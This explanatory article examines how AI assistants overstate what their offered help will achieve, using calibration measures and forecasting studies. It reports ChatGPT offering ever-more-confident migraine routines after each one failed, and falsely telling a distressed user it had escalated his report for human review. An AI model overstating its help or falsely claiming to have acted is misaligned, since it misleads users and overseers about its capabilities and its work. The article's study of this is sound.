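# How AI assistants overstate what their offered help will achieve, and how such offers could be calibrated

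## What does an offer of help promise, and when is the promise calibrated?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often end a reply by suggesting a routine to try, a document they could draft or a step they could take next. An offer here is a statement in which an assistant proposes help it has not yet given. Most offers also suggest how well the help will work, and a user deciding whether to spend time on it has little else to judge by. Implied efficacy is the chance and size of success that a reasonable reader would infer from the wording. An offer is overstated when its implied efficacy exceeds what the help achieves. Researchers have studied whether language models know what they know, how good their advice is and whether they finish tasks. They have hardly studied offers themselves, so much of the evidence applies to offers only by analogy.

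In September 2025, the journalist Lila Shroff wrote in The Atlantic about a conversation with ChatGPT about a migraine. ChatGPT offered a 5-minute routine to stop a headache. When the routine failed, ChatGPT offered a 2-minute version, then a 1-minute "instant migraine hack".

ChatGPT asked the user for less time at each step, from five minutes to two to one, while the promised effect grew from stopping a headache to stopping a migraine instantly. Yet the evidence for such promises had weakened, since the main new information was that ChatGPT's earlier help had not worked. People are more likely to finish one minute of exercises than five, but that is no reason to expect the shorter routine to work better for those who do it. This single case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is, though journalists and users have reported others like it.

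### What the wording commits the assistant to

Philosophers of language class promises as commissives, speech acts that commit the speaker to a future course of action. *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (Searle and Vanderveken, 1985) treats a promise as an obligation to do something for the hearer's benefit, and an offer as a promise that binds only once the hearer accepts. So when the user types "yes", ChatGPT is committed to providing a five-minute routine, but not to ending the headache, because that would be an effect of the routine rather than an action by ChatGPT. The phrase "to stop a headache" describes the routine, and so functions as a claim about the world. On Searle and Vanderveken's analysis, a guarantee openly contains both a claim and a promise, since the guarantor asserts that something will hold and promises compensation if it does not. An assistant's offer can sound like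 a guarantee, but the user receives no compensation if the headache continues.

An assistant that offers help often does not state how much the help will achieve, so the user has to infer it. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) called a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it an implicature. In his example, a motorist has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The motorist infers that the garage is open, or at least may be, because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. This inference rests on a presumption that speakers cooperate by giving as much information as the exchange needs, staying relevant, and saying nothing for which they lack adequate evidence. An implicature can be false even when the speaker's words are true, so a passer-by who knows that the garage has closed misleads the motorist without lying.

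If an assistant asks someone in pain "Want a 5-minute routine to stop a headache?", a reader who presumes cooperation concludes that the routine has a decent chance of working and that the assistant has grounds for thinking so. Otherwise the offer would be pointless. Strictly speaking, a question asserts nothing, and Grice defined "implicature" for statements. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature* notes that people convey claims through questions too.

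How much an offer of help promises depends largely on its verb. "Stop" means the pain will end, while "may ease" means some relief on some occasions, and a reader who sees the weaker phrase will tend to infer that the evidence did not support the stronger one. *Use of a fixed combination of acetylsalicylic acid, acetaminophen and caffeine* (Diener, Gold and Hagen, 2014) pooled four randomised trials in which 1,900 people with tension-type headache treated their attacks with a triple painkiller, acetaminophen (paracetamol) alone or a placebo. Two hours after the triple painkiller, 66.6% of headaches had faded to mild pain or none but only 28.5% had gone, so a promise to ease a headache would have been kept more than twice as often as a promise to stop it.

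A promise of fast relief is less likely to come true than a promise of relief with no deadline. One hour after people took the triple painkiller, 8.6% of headaches had gone. The trials measured nothing earlier and tested only pills, so they can't rule out that some breathing or pressure exercise works within minutes. Still, the one-hour result suggests that "instant" relief is a large claim.

The scope of an offer matters in a similar way. Someone with a bad headache would ordinarily expect less from a general remedy, but a phrase like "even if severe" removes the reason to expect less. In the trials, 28.5% of all headaches had gone after two hours, compared with 20.2% of those that began as severe. Grice observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause. Here, the implicature stands unless the assistant adds something like "though it helps only some people".

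There are good objections to reading this much into a chatbot's closing line. Users may discount "instant hack" heavily, as they do advertising copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports two more general problems with Grice's theory. People in a conversation often have diverging goals, so the presumption of cooperation can fail, and the reasoning that yields the right implicature in one case yields wrong ones in others. Nobody can therefore derive from the words alone that "stop" means an 80% chance. It is more sensible to measure implied efficacy by showing people an offer and asking what chance of success they infer from it. Because this measures the reader's expectation, it also avoids the question of whether a language model has the beliefs or intentions that Grice's account requires of a speaker.

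### From accepting an offer to getting the result

For a user to get the promised result through the help, the assistant has to deliver it, the user has to follow it, and it has to work. Write $D$, $F$ and $W$ for those events. The chance that all of them happen is

$$P(D, F, W) = P(D) \times P(F \mid D) \times P(W \mid D, F)$$

where each term is the chance of one step given that the earlier steps went well. Take some invented numbers. The assistant produces a usable routine after 95% of accepted offers, 60% of the users who receive one carry it through, and the headache ends for 30% of those who do. Then 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.171, so about 17 of every 100 people who said yes both do the routine and lose the headache.

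The delivery rate is close to 1 for a headache routine, which is only text, but it can be much lower for other help. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that promise to act later, as in "I'll remind you tomorrow", when nothing in their software will run tomorrow. The assistant's configuration already determines whether it can keep such a promise when it makes one. Given no tools and no description of their own set-up, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of replies to requests of this kind, mostly by making impossible promises and otherwise by claiming to have done the thing already. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. These rates exclude offers such as "want me to draft it?", which Tang and colleagues count separately because the assistant does run again when the user answers. But an assistant that offers to monitor a price or send a summary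 on Friday can fail in the same way once the user accepts.

The shorter routine can be defended on the second factor, follow-through. Suppose the one-minute version raises follow-through from 60% to 90% but ends 20% of headaches instead of 30%. The product is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.171, the same as for the longer routine. The assistant could reasonably offer either version, but it could not reasonably describe the shorter one as stronger.

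Someone who reads "a routine to stop a headache" probably takes it to mean "if you do it", so the wording should be compared with the success rate among people who did the routine, which is 30% in the first example. A company that wants to know what its offers do for users should use the success rate among everyone who accepted. Either rate is legitimate as long as one says which group it covers. However, if people abandon the routine because they can feel it failing, the rate among those who finish will overstate how well the routine works, because the people it wasn't helping are more likely to have dropped out.

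Some headaches end without help. If 20% would have ended in the same period anyway and 30% end with the routine, the routine adds 10 percentage points, and 20 of every 30 users who recover after doing it would have recovered without it. The benefit is smaller when averaged over everyone who accepts the offer. In the first example, 57 in 100 get the routine and follow it, so the offer ends 5.7 extra headaches per 100 acceptances, assuming that people who don't do the routine recover at the unaided rate.

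Real treatments show a similar pattern. In the trials that Diener and colleagues pooled, 18.0% of headaches were gone two hours after a placebo and 28.5% two hours after the triple painkiller, an added benefit of 10.5 percentage points. For severe headaches, the figures were 10.8% for placebo and 20.2% for the triple painkiller. The figure for acetaminophen alone on severe headaches was 12.1%, too close to placebo to be distinguished from it in these trials. If anything, these figures probably favour the triple painkiller, since two of the three authors worked for its manufacturer and the authors chose the pain-free measure long after the trials had ended, although headache specialists do recommend that measure.

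Migraine, the complaint in the ChatGPT conversation, is a different condition. *Placebo and other psychological interactions in headache treatment* reports that 6 to 9% of adult migraine patients were free of pain after two hours on placebo, compared with 29% on active drugs. The placebo rate may be higher than the rate with no treatment, because taking a pill and expecting relief may itself help. The untreated rate is unknown because, according to the review, no trial of acute headache treatment has included a third group that got nothing.

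If expectation relieves pain, "this will stop your headache" might work slightly better than "this may help", which would make the overstatement partly true. This gives some support to confident offers to "ease" a headache, since 28 to 29% of migraine patients on placebo improved. It gives little support to offers to "stop" one, because fewer than one in ten patients on placebo became pain-free, and expectation may not account for all of them.

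### Measuring the match

Suppose readers estimate the probability of success that each of $N$ offers implies. Let $p_i$ be their estimate for offer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the promised result came and 0 if it did not. The average implied probability minus the observed success rate, $\bar{p} - \bar{y}$, has no settled name, so we can call it the "inflation gap". If readers think "stop" implies an 80% chance of success and the routine works for 30% of those who do it, the gap is 0.5.

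Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies at every level of confidence:

$$P(y = 1 \mid p = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q$$

Of all the offers that sound 70% sure, 70% should come good. Expected calibration error measures the departure from that ideal. One sorts the offers into bins by implied probability and averages the mismatch, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of offers $n_b$ in it:

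$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

This measure gives the typical distance between how sure the offers sound and how often they succeed. Unlike the inflation gap, it ignores whether offers promise too much or too little, so the two kinds of error can't cancel out.

Discrimination is a different virtue, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to those that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

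$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_i > p_j \mid y_i = 1,\, y_j = 0)$$

with ties counting half. Pick one success and one failure at random, and AUROC is the chance that the success had the higher number. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The Brier score is sensitive to both:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

It is the average squared miss, so lower is better, and a confident error costs far more than a cautious one.

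The measures can differ. Suppose half of the headaches in a population are mild and half are severe, and the routine ends 45% of the mild ones and 15% of the severe ones. Overall, it ends 30%.

| What the wording implies | Inflation gap | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 30% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 95% if mild, 65% if severe | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
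| 45% if mild, 15% if severe | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

An assistant that makes everybody the same modest offer, as in the second row, is calibrated but doesn't tell a person with a severe headache that the routine probably won't help. An assistant can also know which headaches are harder to relieve and still inflate every offer by the same amount, as in the third row. The third assistant needs to lower its numbers, while the second needs to use information about the user. The phrase "even if severe" removes the distinction between severe and milder headaches, which is what makes the last row the best one.

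The same population gives a rough idea of how confident the assistant should have been in the migraine conversation. Before any attempt, the routine has a 30% chance of working on a headache of unknown severity. If it fails, the chance that the headache is severe rises from 50% to 61%, so a second, equally good routine has about a 27% chance of working. If that fails too, a third has about a 24% chance. The decline is small because the two invented groups are fairly similar, and it might not apply to a routine that worked by a quite different mechanism. But whatever the numbers, a failure doesn't justify a more confident offer unless the assistant has learned something in favour of the next remedy.

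### How training could affect the wording

Developers shape an assistant's manner partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives any reply a score $r$ and can stand in for the raters on far more replies than people could read. In the common version, the predicted chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B is $1/(1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$, so the chance rises with A's lead in score. Developers then train the assistant to give replies that score well, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as.

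This procedure is not well suited to judging offers of help. A rater comparing two closing lines normally has only the text, because nobody has tried the routine yet. The rater must therefore choose between an honest "this helps about three people in ten" and a hopeful "this will stop it" based on how they read. Raters may still prefer the honest line, because they find the hopeful one pushy or have been told to mark down hype.

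### What overstated offers are not

A false factual claim, such as "Acetaminophen cures migraine," is wrong when the assistant makes it, and a reader can check it without trying the remedy. An offer of help can be overstated without containing a false sentence, if it leads the user to expect the help to work more often than it does. One failed routine cannot show that an offer was overstated, because even a remedy that works 90% of the time fails one user in ten. Showing it requires either the outcomes of many offers or good outside evidence about the remedy.

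An assistant that flatters overrates the user's work, for example by calling a mediocre business plan brilliant. When it offers "a pitch investors can't refuse", it overrates its own work. The two habits may well have the same cause in training, if raters like pleasant replies, but fixing one could leave the other in place.

Most closing lines imply too little about results to be overstated. Tang and colleagues don't count "feel free to ask anytime" as a commitment, because they consider it a courtesy. "Want me to put this in a table?" does commit the assistant to making a table, but it implies almost nothing about what the table will do for the user, who can see at a glance whether it was worth having. Such offers can still be tiresome, and they may suit a company that wants longer conversations.

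## Which overstated offers have been documented?

In some of the recorded cases, ChatGPT offered to do something it couldn't do. In others, it could provide the tip or routine it offered but overstated what that was likely to achieve. Nearly all the cases that reporters and users have described involve ChatGPT, which may reflect how many people use it as much as how it behaves.

### Offers that ChatGPT could not carry out

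Lila Shroff's article in The Atlantic, the source of the migraine conversation, also describes a simpler failure. ChatGPT offered a link to a Spotify playlist but could not supply it, so the playlist's quality made no difference. A user discovers such a failure quickly and loses little.

For nearly a month, ending in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Near the end, Brooks wrote that OpenAI needed to hear about what had happened, and ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT said that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also raised one manually.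 A few hours later he asked for the status of his report, and ChatGPT said that the conversation was now marked for human review.

OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review. ChatGPT also cannot see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation. So it had no grounds for its claim about the automatic flag, though the claim might have been true by luck.

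ChatGPT made this offer in response to Brooks's request for the report, not as an unprompted closing line. It proposed help it had not yet given, and within hours it claimed that the help was complete. Tang and colleagues counted both failures in their tests of impossible promises. Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it could really do this, as a careful user would, and got a more detailed false answer, so at least in this case, asking the assistant was not a reliable way to check the offer.

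Brooks eventually wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, so the false promise only delayed his report. A more trusting user might have believed "marked for human review" and never written. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died that April and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, which it had no way to do.

Adler recommends that companies give a chatbot an up-to-date list of its product's features and test regularly whether it describes them honestly. The need for a list has probably grown since, because ChatGPT's features now vary so much between accounts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, on September 29, 2026 the company began introducing "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. Since late October, some dots have been able to text their users. ChatGPT could therefore keep the promise "I'll text you if anything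 changes" for an American on the Pro plan who has set up a dot, but not for somebody on the free plan. OpenAI also removes features. In May 2026 it removed canvas, a separate editing window, from GPT-5.5 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT. Because of changes like these, a model can't rely on what it learned in training about its features.

### Offers that promised too much

In March 2026, ChatGPT users on Reddit began comparing another kind of closing line, and MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* collected several from a March 7 discussion. One user asked about wolf cuts, a shaggy 1970s hairstyle, and ChatGPT ended its reply by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut, without naming the mistake. ChatGPT offered to tell another user "the one life changing hack you might have missed", which would take three minutes. A third offer was for a "foolproof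 method" that all fashion photographers supposedly use.

ChatGPT can deliver a hair tip or a photography method, since both are only text, but the problem is how it describes them. "Foolproof" implies a 100% success rate, and "life changing" implies a large effect that few three-minute hacks would probably have.

The hairdressing line is harder to fault, because "can completely ruin it" is true if the mistake has ever ruined a haircut. But the user cares about how much the warning helps. Suppose the mistake spoils 5 wolf cuts in 100 and warning the stylist prevents 3 of those. The warning then raises the chance of a good haircut from 95% to 98%. That is worth having, but a reader who sees such an ominous line will probably imagine a much bigger difference.

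These endings also leave out information. ChatGPT could have named the mistake in about as many words as it used to advertise it. The answer should have included the mistake if it really does ruin haircuts, and the ending exaggerated it if it hardly matters. It makes sense to ask before producing longer work, such as a full training plan or a ten-page document, because the user may well not want it, but that reason doesn't apply to a single tip.

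More seriously, some users said that the promised information did not exist or that ChatGPT never shared it. MediaCat reported these claims without testing them. A screenshot of ChatGPT's closing offer isn't enough to check them, because it doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote after the user accepted.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the March 3 post that launched ChatGPT's new everyday model, includes some endings of this kind. It compares replies from the new model with replies from its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant. One prompt asked about the biggest signing of the baseball offseason and why it mattered for the sport's longer-term outlook. Both replies ended with an offer that began "If you want, I can also". The older model offered to work out whether the signing helped or undermined competitive balance in the long term. The newer one offered to explain "why this offseason felt quieter than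 expected despite huge implications", and added that this was an interesting signal about the league's next phase. The user had already asked about the long term, so both models were offering part of the answer as an extra.

Another prompt in the same post was "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant's reply included questions about the user's age range, the kind of relationship they wanted and what kept going wrong, along with the promise "We can diagnose this properly instead of just blaming the city." Three short answers are probably not enough for anybody to properly diagnose a stranger's love life. GPT-5.3 Instant offered "a sharper take", which is a much smaller promise. On a question about long-distance archery, the new model offered a detailed trajectory model, which is a fair description of something it could write. The newer model's offers were therefore not uniformly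 worse. OpenAI chose these replies to show off the new model, and its comments praise their relevance and tone without mentioning the closing lines, so it presumably did not yet regard them as a fault.

### What OpenAI said and what it changed

OpenAI had already denied that it wants to keep people talking, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025): "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

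OpenAI's first measure, whether users did what they came for, is close to what this reference calls the success rate, so it would be a good thing to track. But OpenAI published no figures for it and did not explain how it would find out whether, for example, a headache had gone. Its second measure is whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This is weaker evidence, because people may return with another question after their headache has gone, or return for the two-minute version because it hasn't.

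There is a commercial reason to doubt the denial. MediaCat points out that ChatGPT had many users who didn't use it much, and that better retention would make it more attractive to advertisers. This motive isn't evidence that anyone at OpenAI asked for teasers. The teasers could also have emerged unintentionally from training, as a later section discusses. OpenAI did not answer MediaCat's request for comment.

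OpenAI did update GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16, 2026, thirteen days after launching it. In a one-sentence entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI wrote that the update "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing", and gave as examples "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

Most of the complaints seem more likely to be about GPT-5.3 Instant than GPT-5.4, the model MediaCat linked to the teasers. GPT-5.4 reached ChatGPT on March 5, two days before the Reddit discussion. OpenAI applied its fix to GPT-5.3 Instant, which it had released on March 3 and called ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI's own examples show that the older GPT-5.2 Instant wrote such lines too.

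The update was an improvement for anyone who found the teasers irritating, but we can infer little from it about whether the remaining offers are accurate. OpenAI described a change to tone and phrasing, and gave no rate of teasers before or after it. One of the three phrases, "If you want", implies nothing about results, so removing it from "If you want, I can give you a 5-minute routine to stop a headache" would leave the same promise.

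Cutting phrases could even raise the inflation gap. In an invented example, an assistant makes 100 offers. Sixty open with "If you want", imply a 50% chance of success on average and succeed 45% of the time. The other forty imply 80% and succeed 40% of the time. Readers would expect 62 successes and get 43, so the gap is 0.19. If the developer removes the first sixty offers, readers expect 32 successes from the remaining forty and get 16, and the gap rises to 0.40. Users are slightly better off in one respect, because the shortfall drops from 19 successes to 16, but the typical offer is much less trustworthy. The real update may have removed the worst offers first, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the release note whether it did.

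The fix also applied to a model that OpenAI has since superseded. GPT-6 began rolling out to ChatGPT's Chat tab on October 7, 2026. The GPT-6 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* covers interactive elements and faster answers but not closing offers. GPT-6 might reduce the need for such offers because it can add further findings to an answer without another prompt, so it could include a tip instead of advertising it. But prompts to continue are starting to appear outside the reply. Since October 9, OpenAI's coding product Codex has had a beta feature that drafts the user's next message, which the user can accept with the Tab key. A rule about the wording of replies would not cover these suggestions.

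### What OpenAI's written rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, October 27 version), a public document on how its models should behave, contains several rules that bear on offers. The assistant must not pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI ("No other objectives"). It should be forthright about its knowledge, confidence and capabilities, and should not withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding ("Do not lie"). It should also convey uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and OpenAI lists predictions of the future among the things an assistant may be uncertain about ("Express uncertainty").

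Together, these rules seem to prohibit most of the offers described so far. The promises to Brooks break the rule on capabilities. A teaser about a mistake that really does ruin haircuts seems to conflict with the rule on withholding information. Calling a method "foolproof" breaks the rule on uncertainty, at least if the user is deciding whether to try it.

Some of the worked examples in OpenAI's *Model Spec* are closely related to overstated offers of help. In one, a user who is short of money wonders about paying for ChatGPT, and OpenAI marks a reply promising "much better results overall" from an upgrade as a violation. In another, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. In the bad reply, the assistant assures him that she will if he is truly sorry. In the good reply, it admits that it can't predict this, then offers, among other things, "communication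 strategies that some people find useful". That offer is about as well calibrated as one can be without a number. In a third example, the assistant fails at a hard maths problem and asks whether the user would like it to keep trying different approaches. OpenAI classes this as having minor issues, but the offer doesn't become more confident after the failure, whereas ChatGPT's headache offers did.

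Some of the rules are easier to override than others. Nobody can override the ban on pursuing revenue for OpenAI. A company building a product on OpenAI's models can override the honesty rule by explicit instruction, although using the output to mislead people may break OpenAI's usage policies. The rule on uncertainty is only a guideline, so even implicit instructions can override it. A shop's chatbot that writes excitable closing lines may therefore be within the guideline if the shop has told it to sound like a salesman.

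OpenAI also tells the assistant to avoid percentages by default and to express uncertainty in ordinary language such as "I think" or "it might be". This makes it harder to check whether an offer is calibrated, because readers interpret "might" differently. The assistant can probably still report a known success rate, such as "about three people in ten recover", because that describes the remedy, not the assistant's own doubt.

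A deeper difficulty is that the rules rank outcomes without weighting them. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI wrote this ranking for answers, but suppose we apply it to offers and give the five outcomes 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If the help works with probability $p$, a confident offer earns $4p$ points on average and a hedged one earns

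$$3p + (1 - p) = 1 + 2p$$

The confident offer scores higher whenever $p$ is above 50%, so an assistant that followed this scoring would sound sure of anything more likely than not. If a confident failure scored −4 instead of 0, the confident offer would score higher only when $p$ is above 83%. Both scorings fit OpenAI's ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine how sure an offer should sound.

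OpenAI has since added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to an August 18, 2026 entry in its *Model Release Notes*. The title closely fits the failure in Brooks's case. Adler had recommended ten months earlier that companies write honesty about a product's abilities into their principles, though the entry doesn't credit him or anyone else. The new section doesn't guarantee that the models will follow it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as partly a target for the company's models, not a claim that they already meet it perfectly.

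### How common are overstated offers?

Nobody appears to have published a rate of inflated offers for ChatGPT or any other assistant. The closest figures are Tang and colleagues' failure rates for promises to act later. These exclude offers of immediate help, which make up most closing lines. They show that GPT-6.1 Sol, a late-2026 model, can still promise things it cannot do. But the researchers wrote their requests to provoke this failure and gave the model no tools, whereas OpenAI's customers use it in products that have many.

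The anecdotes can't show how often assistants overstate their offers, because people share conversations that are funny or alarming. MediaCat reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in March 2026. If one in a million of them received a wildly overstated offer each week, there would be 800 examples a week, more than enough to supply Reddit and the press. The same few screenshots would also appear if the rate were one in ten. Overstated offers are probably underreported too, since someone who tries a routine and still has a headache will usually take a pill without telling anyone about the offer.

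Shroff compared older and newer ChatGPT replies in an archive that OpenAI publishes, and informally compared ChatGPT with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Such comparisons offer some evidence on whether closing lines have changed over time and whether one company's assistant is pushier than another's. They are too small to give a rate, and counting closing lines doesn't measure how often the offered help works. An assistant that seldom makes offers could exaggerate in every one and still look better on such a count than an assistant that ends every reply with an accurate offer such as "Want this as a table?"

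## Can an assistant predict whether it will complete what it offers to do?

When an assistant asks "Want me to fix this bug?", it has not yet tried to fix it. To word the offer accurately, it needs to estimate how often it would complete tasks like this one. Researchers have tested such estimates mainly on programming, where automatic tests show whether the finished code works. They studied the estimates that an accurate offer would depend on, but not closing offers themselves.

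Researchers have studied an assistant's confidence in its finished answers far more than its confidence that it can complete what it offers. Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's testing, that in a surprising number of cases the model "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". Those answers already existed, so the model could have hedged them. An assistant makes an offer before there is an answer to inspect, and the offer affects whether the user spends time on the help at all. By the time the assistant can judge its finished work, the user has already accepted the offer and waited.

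### Forecasts on short programming tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 Python tasks. They instructed each model to give the percentage chance that it would solve the problem in one attempt, without actually solving it, and warned that wrongly predicting success could have very serious consequences. The models attempted the tasks in a separate test. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its forecast. This made the answers genuine forecasts, but it also meant testing the models without an ability they normally have.

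Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still ranked tasks better than chance, giving higher estimates of success on average to the ones they went on to solve. More capable Llama and GPT models did not forecast better than weaker ones. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, although most Claude models still ranked them less well than several Llama and GPT models.

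In a second experiment, the model played a software contractor who was offered nine contracts, one after another. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models in their original group had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used all $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Since half the contracts across these sequences were solvable, a contractor who accepted everything would break even on average, and one who accepted only the solvable contracts would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

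A contractor who cares only about average profit should accept whenever

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 1 = 2p - 1 > 0,$$

that is, whenever the chance of success $p$ is above 50%. If the contractor believes that every contract has an 80% chance, it expects to earn 60 cents on each, accepts them all and earns nothing. GPT-4.1 did roughly this. Its forecasts and its acceptance rate hardly moved over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth, and its profit rose, even though it got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. It had some ability to rank them from the start. It could profit from that ability only once it began to turn down the contracts at the bottom of the ranking.

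Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models acted on their stated forecasts. At each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a cut-off above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them, based on its forecast. Nearly all the decisions fit such cut-offs, whose pattern showed some aversion to risk. So the models chose sensibly given their forecasts, and lost money because the forecasts were too high.

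Telling an assistant to offer only help that is likely to work will achieve little if the assistant already believes its help is likely to work. The contract prompt gave a similar instruction, telling models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did become more cautious, but on the ninth contract every model still predicted success more than half the time. Overconfidence was understandable at first, since nobody had told the models that half the contracts were beyond their ability, but it was harder to excuse by the ninth contract, when they had seen the result of every contract they had accepted.

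### Forecasts on longer tasks

In a test by Barkan and colleagues, only one of ten models, GPT-4o, became much less overconfident about completing a task as it worked on it. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The test used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must fix a reported problem in a real software project. The model could use its tools up to 70 times and gave a new estimate of its chance of success after each use. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, but they also slowly gained it on tasks they would fail. Models with hidden reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

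*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines of code across about four files. A second copy of the same model made the forecasts. Before the work, this copy could read the project's files but not run or change code. After the work, it reviewed the proposed fix.

| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after a search for bugs |
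|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary with the difficulty of the task. An offer based on those forecasts would have described a fix as almost certain, when Gemini delivered one about one time in five.

All three models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success slightly better before the work than after seeing the finished code, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after. With only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance. GPT's figure of 0.62, for example, has a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that a neat-looking fix raises the reviewer's confidence. In one task, involving a web browser's dark mode, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success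 because it lacked a setting's exact name. The reviewer gave 82% after seeing a tidy fix, but the fix failed.

Each of the three models would have done better by always stating its own average success rate. Their Brier scores would have been about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, instead of the 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34 they got from forecasts made before the work. An assistant can't do this without a record of its past results. A second opinion from another assistant would not have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work about whether a task would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

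Results conflict on whether assistants grow more or less confident partway through a task, when they might ask "Shall I keep going?" In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. But the Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment grew more confident. The results may differ because Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to look for signs of confusion in the work so far. The drop in Opus 4.5's estimates was little use for predicting failure, since it was slightly larger on tasks the model went on to solve than on those it failed.

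### A uniform excess and a failure to rank

The last column of the table comes from a prompt that Kaddour and colleagues wrote to counter the reassuring effect of a tidy fix. They told the reviewer to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating the chance of success, rather than asking whether the fix was correct. In one task, a program that fetched book records was leaving out an identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave the one-line fix an 85% chance of success, but the fix failed. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, after noticing that a later step would still drop the identifier.

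The prompt reduced overconfidence in all three models, but it lowered GPT's estimates almost equally for failed fixes (12 percentage points) and successful ones (11 points). Subtracting a constant from every estimate could have about the same effect, and a larger constant would work better because GPT's average estimate was 38 points too high.

Platt scaling is a standard way to choose such a correction. It takes a set of past forecasts with known outcomes and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, so that the corrected forecasts $p'$ match the outcomes as well as possible:

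$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $b$ moves all the forecasts up or down, and $a$ spreads them out or squeezes them together. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, this adjustment cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug-finding prompt only reduced it to 0.30 and cost more than twice as much per task as an ordinary review.

However, the corrected forecasts are less useful than 0.01 suggests. As long as $a$ is positive, the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't change AUROC. GPT's reviews ranked the fixes only slightly better than chance, both before and after rescaling. When forecasts contain so little information, the best correction gives nearly every task about the same forecast, in this case roughly 35%.

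Platt scaling with $a = 0.66$ and $b = -2.14$ exactly corrects the invented headache assistant from the first section that distinguished harder-to-relieve headaches from easier ones but overstated the chance of relief in every offer. For the assistant that implied an 80% chance for everyone, Platt scaling would only lower that to 30% for everyone.

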